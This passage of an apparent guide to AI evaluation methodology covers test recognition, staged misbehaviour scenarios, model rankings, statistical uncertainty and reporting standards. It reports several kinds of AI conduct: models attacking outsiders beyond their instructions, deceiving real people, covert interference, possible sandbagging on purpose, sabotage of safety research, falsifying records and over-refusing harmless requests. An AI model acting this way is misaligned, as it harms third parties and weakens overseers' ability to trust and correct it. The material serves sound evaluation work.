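A model may act more recklessly if it believes its surroundings are simulated and nobody can get hurt. In 89 per cent of runs, Astra stated that its tools' results were fabricated, and Sol did so in 24 per cent. Astra's attack rate of 32 per cent may therefore be higher than it would be on the real internet. The attacks were outside its instructions whether or not the target was real.

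A model can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Apollo, an outside evaluator, told GPT-5.5 in effect that high scores might lead to unlearning or block its deployment, to see whether it would deliberately do badly. OpenAI reports that the model still scored 99.6 to 100 per cent. In 52 per cent of these samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, against 0 per cent in versions without the threat. The scores therefore don't show what GPT-5.5 would do if it didn't suspect a test.

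An obvious check is to compare the runs in which a model voices suspicion that it is being tested with the runs in which it doesn't, but the result is seldom conclusive. In the experiment scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced suspicion in 12 of 20 runs. It interfered covertly in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, which is no evidence of a difference in either direction. The groups are small, and a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

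Studies differ on the size of the effect. Kaplan cites one in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little bearing on their behaviour, and another in which researchers trained a model to act differently whenever it recognised a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell an evaluation from deployment. Any comparison would benefit from measuring recognition separately. The evaluator can ask every model the same open question about the task's purpose after each run and print the recognition rate next to the behaviour rate.

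### The case against staged scenarios

Scenario studies often include caveats that critics can cite against them. If an author revises a scenario until a model misbehaves, the result may reveal more about the scenario than about the model. The model may treat the situation as fiction and play the role it seems to offer, or conflicting instructions may confuse it. A long enough search will also nearly always find some misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in one transcript out of 1,000 on average, a researcher who reads 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of finding a case, and the published example won't show that the researcher read 999 others.

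One clear instance proves that a behaviour is possible, however many other trials go well. Lynch and colleagues present their cases as specific failures for developers to measure and guard against, and advise caution about the frequencies. The July incident supports their view, because agents deceived and targeted real people although nobody had written a scenario to provoke this.

I think the reply succeeds, but only for the claim that the behaviour is possible. A language model can produce almost any output under some prompt, so the importance of an instance depends on how closely the scenario resembles real use and how many drafts came before it. Reports should give both. Assessing the objection about confusion requires evidence from the transcript of what the model appeared to believe, which harmless options it had, and whether it behaves differently when the evaluator removes the ambiguity.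 Even then, it is difficult to build evaluations that predict real-world behaviour, as Anthropic acknowledges in its analysis of its own models' incidents.

### From "did this here" to "tends to do this"

The claims in the table become broader from top to bottom, and each needs more evidence than the one above it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Model A did this here | One complete transcript, read by a person who has ruled out an accident or a grading error, with the manifest |
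| A does this here in about 10 per cent of trials | Independent repeated trials and a small-sample interval |
| A does this here more often than B | The same scenario, wording and harness for both, a test of the difference, and both models' recognition rates |
| A does this more often than B in scenarios of this kind | Dozens of scenarios, chosen by a stated rule before anyone saw results, in several wordings, with the scenario as the unit of analysis |
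| A tends to do this | Similar results in different kinds of situation, evidence that recognising the test doesn't explain them, and records of real use where they exist |

The July transcripts establish that Mythos 5 attacked outsiders who were real people. Anthropic's replays add a rate and a comparison, but only for one point in one transcript. The 100 scenarios support the claim that Mythos 5 attacks outsiders more often than the seven other models in simulated cybersecurity challenges of that kind, although differences in recognition may explain part of the gap between it and the newer Claude models. Järviniemi and colleagues have no evidence from outside cybersecurity, so it remains unclear whether Mythos 5 tends to overstep its instructions in general. Testing that would take new scenarios from other kinds of work, such as accounting or customer service, written before anyone knows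 how Mythos 5 behaves in them.

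## Per-model findings and overall rankings

Testing Mythos 5 in accounting and customer service as well as cybersecurity would give it a profile made up of separate results for each kind of work. Each result is a *per-model finding*, a statement about what one configuration did on stated items, and its truth doesn't depend on what other models did. Readers often want something shorter, so evaluators and journalists produce an *aggregate ranking* by combining each model's results into one number and sorting the models by it.

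### What one number hides

*Fugu vs GLM-5.2 vs Mythos* (Singh, July 2026) collects scores that three companies reported for their own systems. Fugu, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, sends each task to whichever of several other models suits it best. GLM-5.2 comes from the Chinese company Z.ai. The table's mean scores and mean ranks are calculated from the figures above them.

| Test | Claude Mythos | Fugu | GLM-5.2 |
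|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 80.3 | 73.7 | 62.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 80.4 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6 | 95.5 | 91.2 |
| **Mean score** | 85.1 | 83.8 | 78.7 |
| **Mean rank** | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

Each system leads on one test. Mythos has the best mean score and Fugu has the best mean rank, so the same nine scores give a different winner depending on which average is used. These data wouldn't justify a ranking by either average, because each company tested its own system and the Mythos column mixes Mythos with an earlier preview version. But the two averages could also give different winners with controlled data.

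A single overall score also doesn't show what a low-ranked model can do that the leader can't. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) proposes two separate measures. A model is irreplaceable to the extent that it alone achieves the best result on some data sets, and sufficient to the extent that it often matches the best result. A model can therefore be a good default without adding much that is unique, and the only model worth using for a particular job may be a poor default.

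Weaker models often succeed on questions that the overall leader gets wrong. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran 21 models on 16 tests, ten times per question, and estimated the score of an ideal selector that always picks the model most likely to answer a question correctly. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, the best single model scored 35.8 per cent and the ideal selector 49.1. The selector's score is an upper limit, because nobody has such a selector.

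### When a new model reorders the old ones

Suppose that models X and Y take five tests, and the evaluator later adds model Z. The scores are invented.

| Test | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80 | 74 | 72 |
| Maths | 72 | 66 | 64 |
| Science | 85 | 80 | 78 |
| Web research | 58 | 66 | 64 |
| Spreadsheets | 61 | 67 | 65 |

When only models X and Y are compared on the five tests, X ranks first in three and second in two, so its mean rank is 1.4 and Y's is 1.6. Model Z is then added, and it ranks last in the three tests that X wins and between Y and X in the other two. X's ranks are now 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3, with a mean of 1.8. Y's are still 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1.6, so Y now leads even though neither X's nor Y's scores have changed.

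Adding Z to the comparison has not changed any of the per-model findings. X still scores 80 per cent in coding and still beats Y in three of five tests. Only the overall ranking has changed, because it depends on which other models are included.

Z scores two points below Y on every test, as a slightly weaker version of Y might. Y's developer could therefore put Y in first place by also entering a weaker model like Z. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Perlitz and colleagues that demonstrated this way of gaming a ranking.

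Y beats Z on all five tests, so Y has the higher average under any positive weights. When one model is at least as good as another on every test, the evaluator can rank the pair without deciding which tests matter most.

### Averages, ranks and win rates

The *mean score* of model m is

S_m = Σ w_t s_mt,

where s_mt is its score on test t and the weights w_t add up to 1. With equal weights, X averages 71.2 and Y 70.6, and adding Z changes neither figure.

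Tests with widely spread scores have too much influence on the mean. In the table of company results, scores span 18 points on SWE-Bench Pro but only 2 on Terminal-Bench. Mythos's 6.6-point lead over Fugu on SWE-Bench Pro outweighs Fugu's leads on the other two tests. An evaluator can divide each test's scores by their spread, but the spread depends on which models are included, so adding a model could again reorder the others.

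A mean also lets a high score on one measure offset a low score on another. If an evaluator averages coding scores with the share of scenarios in which a model avoids sabotage, a model that sabotages more often can make up the difference by writing better code.

The *mean rank* uses only the order of the models on each test. The *win rate*, the share of opponents that a model beats, contains the same information. With M models and a mean rank of R, and no ties, it is

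W = (M − R) / (M − 1).

When Z is added, X's win rate stays at 60 per cent and Y's rises from 40 to 70. Using ranks solves the problem of unequal spreads by discarding the size of every gap, so GLM-5.2's 0.6-point lead over Fugu on Terminal-Bench counts as much as Fugu's 11.6-point lead on SWE-Bench Pro.

Even a better formula for combining ranks can't avoid such problems entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about elections that applies here if we treat each test as a voter and each model as a candidate. Suppose a rule always produces a full ranking of three or more candidates, places one candidate above another whenever every voter does, and orders any two candidates based only on how voters rank those two. Then the rule must always copy the ranking of the same voter.

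### Ratings from pairwise votes

Chatbot Arena, a public website run by LMArena, ranks models by people's preferences. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site turns the votes into ratings with the *Bradley–Terry* model, which statisticians also use for sports:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j)).

Here θ_i is the strength of model i. The software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then rescales them to four-digit scores. According to Huang and colleagues, it handles ties by counting each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss.

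Unlike a plain win rate, this method gives more credit for beating a strong opponent, and it can compare two models that were never matched against each other. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists its assumptions. Matches must be sampled without bias, a chain of matches must connect all the models, and strength must be transitive, so that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C.

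Models with different specialities can break the last assumption, and then Bradley–Terry ratings also depend on which models are compared. Suppose each of the five tests counts as a match between every pair of models. X beats Y by three matches to two. After Z joins, Y has seven wins in total, X has six and Z has two. Bradley–Terry ranks models by total wins when every pair has met equally often, so Y again overtakes X.

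The prompts visitors choose also implicitly weight the Arena's rankings. Huang and colleagues note that common topics include poetry and film recommendations, where much of the vote depends on taste. Someone buying coding software may not care about either topic.

### Indices of a single ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many tests by assuming that one underlying ability drives the scores on all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the statistical framework, in which the expected score of model m on test t is

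σ(α_t(C_m − D_t)).

This is the earlier capability formula for single items applied to whole tests, with capability C_m, difficulty D_t and steepness α_t.

An index built from easy and hard tests can compare models that haven't taken the same tests. An old model may have taken only easy tests and a new one only hard ones, but models that took both kinds link the two scales. A single test distinguishes models only within a limited range of ability, because weak models all fail it and strong ones all get top scores. The index can therefore track progress over several years, which no single test can do.

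The index is less useful for choosing between models with different strengths. If X and Y have nearly the same capability, the formula predicts nearly the same score for both on every test, but their actual scores differ by 5 to 8 points, with X ahead on some tests and Y on others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also finds several leading developers close together at the frontier, where buyers most want to know who is first.

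Whether a single ability is enough to explain models' scores remains unsettled. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) compares a single index with models that use several factors, in part by leaving out one test at a time and checking which approach predicts the missing scores with less error. According to its subtitle, tests of structure and tests of prediction give conflicting results for economic benchmarks, which are meant to reflect valuable work. An evaluator who publishes a single index should therefore check how well it predicts each model's individual scores and report the large errors.

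### Weights and versions

Weighting all five tests equally is also a choice. With equal weights, X has a higher average than Y. If the evaluator instead groups coding, maths and science as "technical" and the other two tests as "office work", and gives each group half the weight, Y leads by 69.9 to 69.3. Both schemes sound reasonable, so which model ranks first depends on how the evaluator groups the tests.

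Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 61 on one version of its Intelligence Index and 53 on a later one. The two versions are different measures, so the drop isn't evidence that Astra got worse. A rival that scored 57 on the later version would be ahead of Astra, but would seem to be behind if compared with Astra's earlier 61. An index score therefore needs its version number, and a trend needs older models rescored on the new version.

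### The luck of the winner

Suppose four models each have a true score of 70 per cent, answer 200 questions and make independent errors. Each score then has a standard error of 3.2 points. The highest of four draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.03 standard errors above the centre, so the expected score is about 73 for the top model and about 67 for the bottom one. A table of four equal models would therefore typically show a gap of nearly 7 points between first and last.

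Luck inflates the winner's score more when more models are compared. The multiplier is 1.54 for ten equally strong models and 1.87 for twenty. The excess shrinks if the models answer the same questions, since their errors are then correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the excess for four models falls from 3.3 points to 2.4. When the models differ in strength, the strongest usually wins and luck adds less to its score. Xu and colleagues found an inflation of 0.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, much less than in these examples.

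The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on fresh items and report the second score, which has an expected value of 70 in the example.

Fowler and colleagues had to correct a related error in their estimate of the ideal selector. With ten runs per question, the model with the best record on a question may only have been lucky on it. Taking the best record for every question and averaging adds up this luck. For L equal models and G runs per question, they approximate the expected top result as

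μ + σ√(2 ln L / G),

where μ is the true success rate and σ the variation between single runs. The formula gives the right pattern, with more bias from more models and less from more runs, but it overstates the effect for a small group. For four models it gives a multiplier of 1.67 instead of 1.03.

Their main correction is to calculate the selector's score with different numbers of runs, fit a curve to the results and read off the value the curve approaches as the number of runs grows. As a check, they fit a statistical model that gives every question a difficulty and a topic, and every AI model an aptitude for each topic. They then pick the AI model with the highest estimated chance of success instead of the one with the best raw record.

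Averaged over the 16 tests, the correction lowered the selector's accuracy from 89.4 to 88.8 per cent. On BigCodeBench, accuracy fell from 53.6 to 49.1 per cent, so luck could have a substantial effect on a single test. Fowler and colleagues warn that extrapolating from ten runs is risky, because the simplest form of the curve became accurate only at about 50 runs.

### Rank intervals and tied groups

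A rank needs a margin of error as much as a score does. An evaluator can test every pair of models for a significant difference, correct for the number of tests, and then give each model a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse.

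The table applies this to the four scores from the beginning of the report, treating them as results of the intrusion test with five trials per task. It uses Holm's correction and the standard errors calculated earlier for a gap between two scores, which are 1.8 points on these 100 tasks and 3.0 points for such tasks in general.

| Model | Score | Rank on these 100 tasks | Rank on such tasks in general |
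|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 |
| B | 72 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| C | 70 | 2 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| D | 68 | 2 to 4 | 1 to 4 |

On these tasks, A is better than C and D, but B can't be distinguished from any other model. The evaluator can report two overlapping groups, one with A and B and the other with B, C and D. For such tasks in general, all four models form one group, and the data don't support ranking them from 1 to 4.

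When a ranking combines several tests, it is easier to bootstrap the items in every test and report the middle 95 per cent of each model's ranks. That range doesn't reflect uncertainty from the choice of tests, so the evaluator should also drop each test in turn and check whether the ranking changes.

### How few votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes someone would have to remove from an arena to change which model ranks first. Trying every combination would take far too long, so their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the ratings to confirm the result.

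In a historical Chatbot Arena data set, removing 2 of 57,477 votes moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version. The version that moved up had lost both votes to far weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed the top five. MT-bench, which has 80 carefully written questions, expert judges and only six models, was much more stable. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 human judgements.

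This is a worst case, because the method looks for the most damaging votes, and losing two random votes would almost never matter. The result mainly means that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied. A rank interval should reveal such a tie, but Huang and colleagues also found arenas where the published intervals put one model alone in first place, yet it lost that position when a small fraction of votes was removed. The number of votes that must be removed to change the leader is therefore worth reporting alongside the interval.

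### The dispute over private testing

A developer can exploit chance variation in scores by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. They argue that this selection inflates ratings and favours the few companies that use it. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

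To measure the effect, they secretly entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them. They found much larger gains in simulations, but their figures are inconsistent. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another reports about 50 points from 20.

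LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrarily chosen variance. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive. The response also points out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, and says that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows.

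LMArena is right that the copies' intervals overlap. Each extended about 21 points either way, so chance easily explains a gap of 17. But this supports the complaint about selection, because a developer with many variants can exploit chance. With intervals that wide, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 21 points too high on average. That inflation is smaller than in the simulations but larger than in LMArena's estimate, which assumes more votes.

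New votes remove this luck only if they eventually outnumber the votes that guided the choice. They don't remove the effect of choosing a variant that actually suits Arena voters. LMArena regards that effect as a benefit, since the site helps developers find their best model. The chosen variant may or may not be better at other work. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first public replies didn't address the point about picking the best score and withdrawing the rest.

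LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. By September 2025, LMArena's policy also provided for a public log of changes to its method. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including permanent publication of every variant's score and a limit on private variants, such as three at a time.

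### A comparison reported by behaviour

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and reported the results by behaviour instead of ranking the models. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. These models are now old, but the exercise is still a useful example of method. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) covers Anthropic's half, and OpenAI (2025) published the other half on the same day.

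Both companies used public APIs and relaxed some of the safety filters outside the models, but their set-ups otherwise differed. In its main automated tests, Anthropic ran the Claude models without extended reasoning, while OpenAI usually switched reasoning on. Anthropic's harness, built for Claude, passed tool calls as plain text, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool errors in about 6 per cent of transcripts. In one test, OpenAI took prompts that people had developed by attacking particular models and ran them on the others, which may have had different weaknesses.

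| Behaviour | Tested by | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with misuse | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated most readily; o3 and Sonnet 4 were the most cautious |
| Flattering users or endorsing delusions | Anthropic | Every model except o3 struggled to some degree |
| Refusing harmless requests | Anthropic | Rare for all; o3 had the highest rate, about 4 per cent |
| Keeping to the system's instructions | OpenAI | The Claude models did about as well as o3 or slightly better |
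| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training) | OpenAI | The Claude models scored below o3 and o4-mini, partly because of grader errors |
| Inventing facts | OpenAI | The Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused less and invented more |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

No model is best in every row, and some rows can't be scored without a value judgement. For example, suppose one model answers 20 per cent of questions correctly, gets 10 per cent wrong and refuses the rest, while another gets 50 per cent right and 40 per cent wrong. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses c points and a refusal scores zero, the first model scores higher whenever c is greater than 1. The appropriate value of c would be different for a medical service than for a quiz app.

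Both companies limited their conclusions. Bowman and colleagues did not prioritise precise numerical comparisons, since they knew their own models better and had more access to them. They consider clear differences between models informative, but call the absolute scores from their automated auditor meaningless because these depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. OpenAI said it was not aiming for "apples-to-apples comparisons" and warned against "sweeping claims".

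Condensing a model's profile into one sentence can lose an important exception, even when the researchers are careful. Anthropic concluded in its summary that o3 and o4-mini were, overall, aligned as well as its own models or better, but its detailed account describes o4-mini as worse on many counts, including cooperation with misuse.

### When a ranking is defensible

If a report publishes only a profile of each model, its readers still have to choose between models. A buyer with one contract has to pick one model, and a regulator with staff to inspect two models out of twenty has to decide which two. Without an explicit ranking, they will make their own, perhaps from the test they have heard of. A ranking with stated weights is easier to criticise than a choice based on impressions.

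The weights should come from the decision the ranking is meant to inform. X is six points better than Y at coding and eight points worse at web research. For a buyer whose work consists of these two tasks, X has the higher weighted average whenever coding makes up more than 8/14 of the work, or about 57 per cent. A buyer who knows that coding is 80 per cent of the work can choose X without settling on exact weights. If the buyer knows only that the share is between 50 and 65 per cent, either model could have the higher average, and the buyer may reasonably choose on price.

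Some results shouldn't enter the average. For example, a buyer can require that a model leave customer records intact in every test scenario, then rank only the models that pass. Regulators often need a limit like this more than a ranking, because the safest of twenty models may still be too dangerous to release. Whether a model exceeds a limit is a per-model finding, so it doesn't change when a worse model comes out.

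A ranking is defensible if the evaluator fixed the tests, weights and limits for a stated use before seeing the scores, and ran every model under the conditions the comparison requires. The order should also stay the same if the weights change within reason or any one test is removed. Models that the data can't separate should share a place. If the leader changes under these checks, the evaluator can still recommend a shortlist. For X, Y and Z, the shortlist would be X and Y, since Z is worse than Y at everything.

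## Writing the report

Suppose an accounting firm wants a model to enter suppliers' invoices into its books, and an evaluator has tested models P, Q and R. The firm will probably read one page of the report, while an auditor may want to recalculate every number. One report can serve both if the claim comes first and the evidence follows in the order readers need it.

### From the question to the logs

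The opening paragraph gives the question and the claim. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to state why they ran the test and which contexts of use it applies to. Here the opening might be: "We compared how often three models enter an invoice correctly in harness H, with at most 200,000 tokens per task. Before the run, we chose P against Q as the main comparison."

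The report next lists the configurations, with one line for each model's exact version and settings. A separate table shows only the differences, so that readers don't have to find them by comparing the lines.

| Setting | Model P | Model Q | Model R | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Developer's API | Developer's API | Open weights at one provider | Unknown; R's score on a public test matched its developer's |
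| Reasoning effort | High | High | No such setting | Part of the comparison |
| Output limit | 64,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | At most 2.5 points for R |

The 2.5 points come from the 10 trials out of 400 in which R reached its output limit. Even if all 10 had succeeded, R would still be behind Q.

The results for each model follow. Each model attempted 400 invoice tasks once each and 12 scenarios 20 times each. In every scenario, someone presses the model to falsify a record.

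| Result | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 312 of 400 | 304 of 400 | 268 of 400 |
| Pass rate (95% interval) | 78.0% (73.7 to 81.8) | 76.0% (71.6 to 79.9) | 67.0% (62.2 to 71.4) |
| Wrong entries | 80 | 79 | 121 |
| Refusals | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| Outputs cut off | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Cost per task | $0.42 | $0.19 | $0.08 |
| Scenarios with a falsified record (95% interval) | 0 of 12 (0 to 24%) | 1 of 12 (1 to 35%) | 3 of 12 (9 to 53%) |
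| Trials with a falsified record | 0 of 240 | 14 of 240 | 15 of 240 |
| Trials in which the model suspected a test | 146 of 240 | 29 of 240 | 22 of 240 |

Readers can use the counts to apply a different scoring rule from the evaluator's. Refusals count as failures in the pass rates. Excluding them gives 78.4 per cent for P and 78.8 for Q, which reverses their order, so the reversal should be reported next to the headline figures.

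The paired comparisons need their own table, because readers can't work them out from the totals.

| Pair | Only the first passed | Only the second passed | Gap in points (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 36 tasks | 28 tasks | 2.0 (−1.9 to 5.9) | 0.38 |
| P and R | 74 tasks | 30 tasks | 11.0 (6.1 to 15.9) | below 0.001 |
| Q and R | 70 tasks | 34 tasks | 9.0 (4.1 to 13.9) | below 0.001 |

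ISED recommends confidence intervals in almost every report. It gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 on 100 questions, and warns that because their intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to prefer the second. Overlap alone can mislead, but the warning holds here whichever questions each model got right. Even if the second model correctly answered every question the first did and four more, the exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.125.

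The report gives any ranking after the comparisons, along with the rule that produced it: "Models share a place if the paired test, with Holm's correction, does not show a significant difference between them. P and Q share first place, and R is third." The firm could then choose Q because it costs less than half as much as P. If the firm had decided in advance to exclude any model that falsified a record in the scenarios, only P would remain.

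The limits should be specific to this test. The 400 invoices came from one firm and were all in English. With this many tasks, the test had at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between P and Q only if the true gap was about 5.6 points or more. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST similarly cautioned against overinterpreting early results from its new testing programme, because the first version has relatively few data sets and tasks.

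The report closes with the evaluator's interests and the location of the manifest and logs.

### Five overstated sentences

As a secondary test, the evaluator also ran P in its developer's harness, where it passed 346 of the 400 tasks (86.5 per cent). Each draft sentence below is based on a correct number from this comparison.

| Draft | Supported version | Fault in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| "Model P leads with 78 per cent." | "P passed 78.0 per cent of the tasks and Q passed 76.0. Chance could explain the gap." | Calls a small gap a lead |
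| "Model P is 10 points better than Q at invoices." | "P passed 86.5 per cent in its developer's harness. In the shared harness, P passed 78.0 per cent and Q 76.0." | Credits the model with the effect of the harness |
| "Model Q tends to falsify records." | "When a manager asked it to backdate an invoice, Q did so in 14 of 20 trials (48 to 85 per cent). It falsified nothing in the other 11 scenarios." | Turns a rate in one scenario into a tendency |
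| "Model P is safe to use with financial records." | "P falsified no record in 12 scenarios. Up to about a quarter of such scenarios could still lead it to do so, and it suspected a test in 61 per cent of trials." | Treats the absence of cases as proof of safety |
| "Models P and Q are equally accurate." | "We found no significant difference between P and Q. The data are compatible with a lead of 5.9 points for P or 1.9 for Q." | Treats a non-significant difference as equality |

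The first and last drafts describe the same 2-point gap. An evaluator who deletes "leads" can easily overcorrect and write "equal", so the safest choice is to include the interval in the sentence.

A report can also overstate a result by naming the test too broadly. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH to its source. Artificial Analysis published the figure as the model's accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500. MATH is the name of a family of tests, so calling the figure a MATH score implies a broader result than anyone measured.

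### What goes wrong in launch tables

Several of the earlier cases involve the score tables developers publish when they release a model. The damage to the comparison depends on what changed between the columns.

The runs behind Anthropic's successive SWE-bench Verified scores differ in the number of tasks and attempts, the tools and the use of reasoning. Averaging over 25 attempts affects comparisons least, because it makes a score more precise without changing its expected value, whereas counting the best of 25 would have raised it. The 11 tasks missing from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's run can change its score by at most 2.2 points. But finding the effect of removing a planning tool or turning on reasoning requires running the older model again.

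That history comes from OpenAI, which has critiqued the test and competes with Anthropic. Readers should check it against the method notes in Anthropic's announcements before relying on it.

The score chosen for an older model affects how much progress a new one appears to make. When Sol's ExploitBench score in OpenAI's launch post for Astra was revised from 5.5 to 11.5 per cent, Astra's apparent improvement over Sol shrank by 6 percentage points. The later score is a fairer measure of what Sol can do, but it comes from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. The table could include both scores, labelled by reasoning level, with a dated note about the revision.

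The comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with Sol's 7.8 went wrong because people copied both scores with the name of the test but not the names of the two harnesses. The row label should include the harness, as in "ARC-AGI-3, standard harness", because people who copy a score rarely copy its footnote. A score taken from a rival's own publication should be marked as such in its cell, because the developer who compiled the table didn't control how that test was run.

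### What public results leave out

Reuel and colleagues built a tool that combines published results with information about the tests and models, and applied it to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. They first looked for the minimum information needed to repeat a test. They required only the temperature and output limit for ordinary tests, and added the harness, plan and run limits for tests of agents.

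At least one of these fields was missing in 96.5 per cent of cases, where a case is one model's result on one measure. The output limit was missing in 95.6 per cent and the temperature in 93.9 per cent. In the tests of agents, the plan and the limits were missing every time.

Reuel and colleagues had results from both the developer and an independent evaluator for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. The independent evaluators' records had 16.6 per cent of the basic fields filled in on average, while the developers' records had none.

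Developers probably disclose more than these figures suggest. The tool draws on the Every Eval Ever database, which takes many results from leaderboards. If a developer gave the output limit in a PDF and nobody copied it into the database, the field counts as missing. A missing temperature may also be harmless for models that don't let users set one. Still, a reader who compares models through leaderboards faces the same gaps, even if developers disclosed the settings elsewhere.

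Independent checks are rare. For 98.2 per cent of model and benchmark combinations, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5 per cent threshold in 94 of 181 groups. Some of those differences may be noise, because the threshold does not account for chance, but a buyer who finds a single published score cannot know whether a second evaluator would get a similar one.

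The tool shows researchers which fields are missing from a record, and shows other readers the same gaps in plain sentences, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." An evaluator can do the same in a report by putting the plain sentences on the first page and the technical version in the table of differences.

### Current guidance and its status

The most detailed American guidance is still best cited as a draft. NIST announced the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to that draft. It is worth checking whether NIST has issued a final version before quoting the draft as settled guidance.

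The draft came from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, so newer documents appear under that name. CAISI also produced a template for evaluation reports. ISED recommends such templates as long as they stay flexible, because rigid ones could encourage evaluators to game them.

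| Document | Status | Main content for a report |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary; public draft of January 2026 | Practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results |
| The International Network's document | Best-practice guidance, completed in July 2026 | Purpose, model version, provider, settings, full logs and uncertainty |
| ISED's post | Advice from a member of the Network | Purpose, method, model specifications, limitations and conflicts of interest |
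| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Commitments for developers that sign it | Evidence that evaluations are valid and reproducible |

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Network's document as its first of this kind. The document builds on the NIST draft, and ISED describes its proposals as consistent with both. Under all three, evaluators should decide the evaluation's purpose first and state exactly what they tested.

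The Network's document and ISED's post differ mainly in what they cover. The Network's document excludes the interpretation of results, tests of agents and tests of behavioural tendencies. For agents, it refers readers to other guidance, including NIST's draft, which covers agent systems as well as language models. ISED's post discusses interpretation at length and isn't limited to automated tests. For the accounting firm's comparison, the Network's document would help with running the invoice tasks and keeping the logs, but would help little with the falsification scenarios or with deciding what to conclude from them.

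The EU Code instead names the properties that an evaluation must have. According to the Network, an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result comes from what the evaluator meant to test and not from a fault in the method, so the table of set-up differences is part of the evidence for it. External validity means the result holds in real conditions, which depends on how the invoices and scenarios were chosen. The manifest and logs support reproducibility.

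In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened further draft guidance for comment until 22 February. The Network's document also leaves out studies of uplift, which is the extra help that a system gives a person with a task.

### What to withhold, and how to say so

ISED wants evaluators to publish as much as they can, except dangerous material, methods of attack and test questions that future models could train on. It distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can receive sensitive details under controls, and the developer may need the full account of a weakness to fix it.

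When the questions are secret, ISED suggests describing how the evaluator created and checked them, perhaps with invented examples. Scale AI comes close to this with DualChem, a test on chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop reports that Scale keeps the data inaccessible to models but discloses that the test has 600 questions and which subjects they cover. Scale also discloses that experts chose the questions and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. These details let readers judge whether the test is relevant to them, though they can't check whether the answers are right.

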